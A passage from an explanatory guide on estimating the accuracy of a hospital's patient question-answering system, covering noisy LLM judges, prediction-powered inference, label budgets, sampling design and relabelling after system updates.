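With only 100 graded answers, a four-point difference between A and A′ could easily be due to chance, but the Rogan-Gladen estimate turns it into 11 points of accuracy. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large random samples, even the plain prediction-powered estimate always has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate.

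### How many labels the proxy saves

The nurse would have to grade about 124 answers to reach a standard error of 0.043 from labels alone. The 2,000 agreement results therefore replace about 24 extra labels. Grading those would take 48 minutes at two minutes per answer, which is probably less time than it takes to build and check the clusters.

The saving depends on the correlation between agreement and correctness, ρ, which is 0.45 in the nurse's table. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can multiply the value of randomly sampled labels by more than

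1 / (1 − ρ²)

when both the proxy and the true grade are yes or no. For the hospital the limit is 1.25. Even a million ungraded answers would raise the proxy's value only from 24 extra labels to 25.

Dorner and colleagues also consider judges that are no better than the system they evaluate, which is common when the system is new and strong. If a judge grades at least half of the answers correctly, but no more than the system gets right, ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can then at most halve the number of labels needed, however many answers it grades. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could at most cut that number to a quarter. The first limit doesn't apply to cluster agreement, which grades 75 of the nurse's answers correctly, while the system gets only 63 right. Its low correlation sets a tighter limit anyway.

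A judge can be right about most answers and still not reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a system answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge accepts 90% of its answers at random. On average, the judge classifies 82% of the answers correctly, and its score equals the true accuracy. But the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the correct labels is 0, so the verdicts add no information to the labels.

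In experiments with models available in 2024, Dorner and colleagues found that the limit was usually well below two on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The gains were larger when the judge gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, but they were still below two for the strongest systems.

A model judge that reads the source passage should save more labels than clusters do. If the judges that Liu and colleagues tested kept the same error rates on the hospital's answers, gpt-6-sol would be worth about 60 extra labels and Perplexity Decider about 90. Perplexity Decider would save more because its verdicts correlate more closely with correctness at this accuracy.

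### ARES and the 150 labels

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) was an early use of prediction-powered inference to evaluate retrieval-augmented systems. The team trained three small judge models on generated questions and answers, one each for context relevance, faithfulness and answer relevance, then used human labels to correct the judges' scores. They tried between 25 and 400 labels and settled on about 150 as the minimum for each new domain. On ten existing systems, their rankings had an average tau of 0.91 with the true ranking for context relevance and 0.97 for answer relevance.

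The ARES paper also reports needing 78% fewer labels than ordinary grading, which used 150 labels for each of nine systems, or 1,350 in total. ARES used one set of 300 for all nine, so most of the saving came from sharing labels between systems. The nine systems were artificial mixtures of good and bad examples in known proportions, from 70% to 90% good. The judges probably made similar mistakes on all of them, which made sharing safe. But tau fell to 0.33 when judges trained on English questions scored other languages.

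Later work has concentrated on the assumptions behind the correction. For example, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes how to build limits on a judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate. Guessing those limits for cluster agreement without labels would be risky, because f can differ a lot between systems.

### Why each system needs its own labels

The hospital's rival system has an agreement rate of 79% and a true accuracy of 75%. If the evaluator saves time by reusing the current system's s and f, the Rogan-Gladen estimate for the rival is 55%. Subtracting the current system's average error of 19 points gives 60%. Both estimates wrongly place the rival below the current system, which is at 63%, because the rival's wrong answers agree much less often than the current system's do. The Rogan-Gladen correction also widens the current system's false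 lead from three points to eight.

Fiedler found the same failure with real models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points that excluded its true lead. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a difference between s and f of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

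Using separate labels for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the Rogan-Gladen interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Weighted prediction-powered inference got the direction right, but it put the lead at 14.9 points and its interval also missed the true value. Fiedler recommends publishing s, f and the difference between them for each system, with intervals. When the difference is close to zero, the evaluator should make a weaker claim, whichever formula they use.

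The nurse should grade both systems' answers to the same questions. On six machine translation datasets, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) found in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that using different questions for each system increased the average variance of the prediction-powered comparison by 11% to 167%. For paired comparisons, the share of labels that a proxy saves is approximately the squared correlation between its score differences and the human score differences. An evaluator should calculate that correlation directly, since a proxy that helps to score one system may not help to compare two.

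Gao and colleagues also warn that the usual significance test can produce too many false positives when there are few labels. They suggest a permutation test, which repeatedly reverses the signs of the differences at random, as a safer choice. A small sample may also not show whether two conditions differ. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) describes a comparison with 48 graded items per condition in which the corrected interval included zero. More labels would have narrowed the interval, but the correction would still have depended on error rates being the same in the graded sample and the data to be scored.

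### Drawing the sample

A simple random sample is the safest choice. The nurse should grade no more than one question from each passage, to keep the grades close to independent. She also shouldn't be able to see whether the answers agree. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which could have influenced the labels.

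Dividing the sample between clusters ensures that each subject gets some labels. If 100 labels were divided in proportion to the hospital's questions, pessary care would get 25, bladder training 12, prolapse surgery 8, catheter care 6, recovery at home 4, and the other 15 clusters 3 each. The plain average of these grades is still a fair estimate of accuracy.

Grading five answers from every cluster would cover small subjects better, but the evaluator would have to weight each cluster's result by its share of the questions. The accuracy estimate for pessary care, which has a quarter of the questions, would depend on only five answers. If accuracy were similar in all clusters, the standard error would rise from 0.048 to about 0.069.

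Weights are especially important if the nurse looks for errors by grading extra disagreements. Suppose she grades 50 answers that agree and 50 that disagree, and finds 37 and 8 correct. The plain average is 45%, which is far too low. Since 82% of all answers agree, the right estimate is

0.82 × 37/50 + 0.18 × 8/50 = 0.64

This sample contains more errors for the developers to study, but its standard error is about 0.052, larger than a simple random sample's. Grading 82 agreements and 18 disagreements would reduce it to 0.043, the same as the best-weighted correction, without calculating λ.

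The sample size needed depends on the decision the estimate will inform. To estimate an accuracy of about 63% to within five percentage points, the hospital needs about 360 labels using labels alone, or about 295 with the best-weighted correction. Separate estimates for each subject would need many more.

### Labelling again after a change

If the evaluator changes only the clusters or the embedding model used to make them, the old grades remain valid because the answers haven't changed. The evaluator only has to recalculate which answers agree. Changing the language model, the prompt or the search produces new answers, which need new grades. Answers about a revised leaflet also need new grades.

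After a system update, the nurse can often avoid grading everything again. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a method that uses labels only for questions where the old and new versions give different results. If the update leaves 1,700 of the hospital's 2,000 answers unchanged, only the other 300 can affect the change in accuracy, so the nurse can estimate it by grading a random sample of those. A model judge can make the most suspicious changes more likely to be sampled. Even a bad judge won't invalidate the estimate, though it will waste labels, as long as every changed answer keeps some minimum chance of selection and the estimate corrects for the unequal chances.

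This works best when many answers stay exactly the same. A new language model may reword nearly all of them, and software that decides whether two wordings mean the same thing can make mistakes. The method also measures only the change in accuracy, so if the original estimate was 63% with a wide interval, the new one will still be uncertain.

### Questions from real users

None of these corrections can make up for unrealistic questions. If the system answers 63% of generated questions correctly but only 50% of patients' questions, grading 10,000 answers to generated questions will still give about 63%. This gap could easily be larger than any gain from the proxy, since generated questions tend to be more specific than the ones people ask.

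Once patients are using the system, the hospital can draw questions at random from its records, after removing personal details. Before launch, receptionists can write down what patients ask, or a small group of patients can try the system. To estimate accuracy, the nurse should keep vague questions and those that the leaflets can't answer, unlike the expert who kept only the relevant and sensible questions for one of the company datasets that van Elburg and colleagues used. She can count a refusal as correct when the leaflets contain no answer.

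Patients' questions don't come with source passages, so the evaluator can't calculate cluster agreement until someone finds a passage that answers each one. Finding passages for 2,000 questions could take longer than grading several hundred answers. A simpler option is for the nurse to grade 100 answers to real questions and report the share that are correct. At the same accuracy, the standard error rises only from 0.043 to 0.048, which is worth accepting to measure the system on the questions it has to answer.
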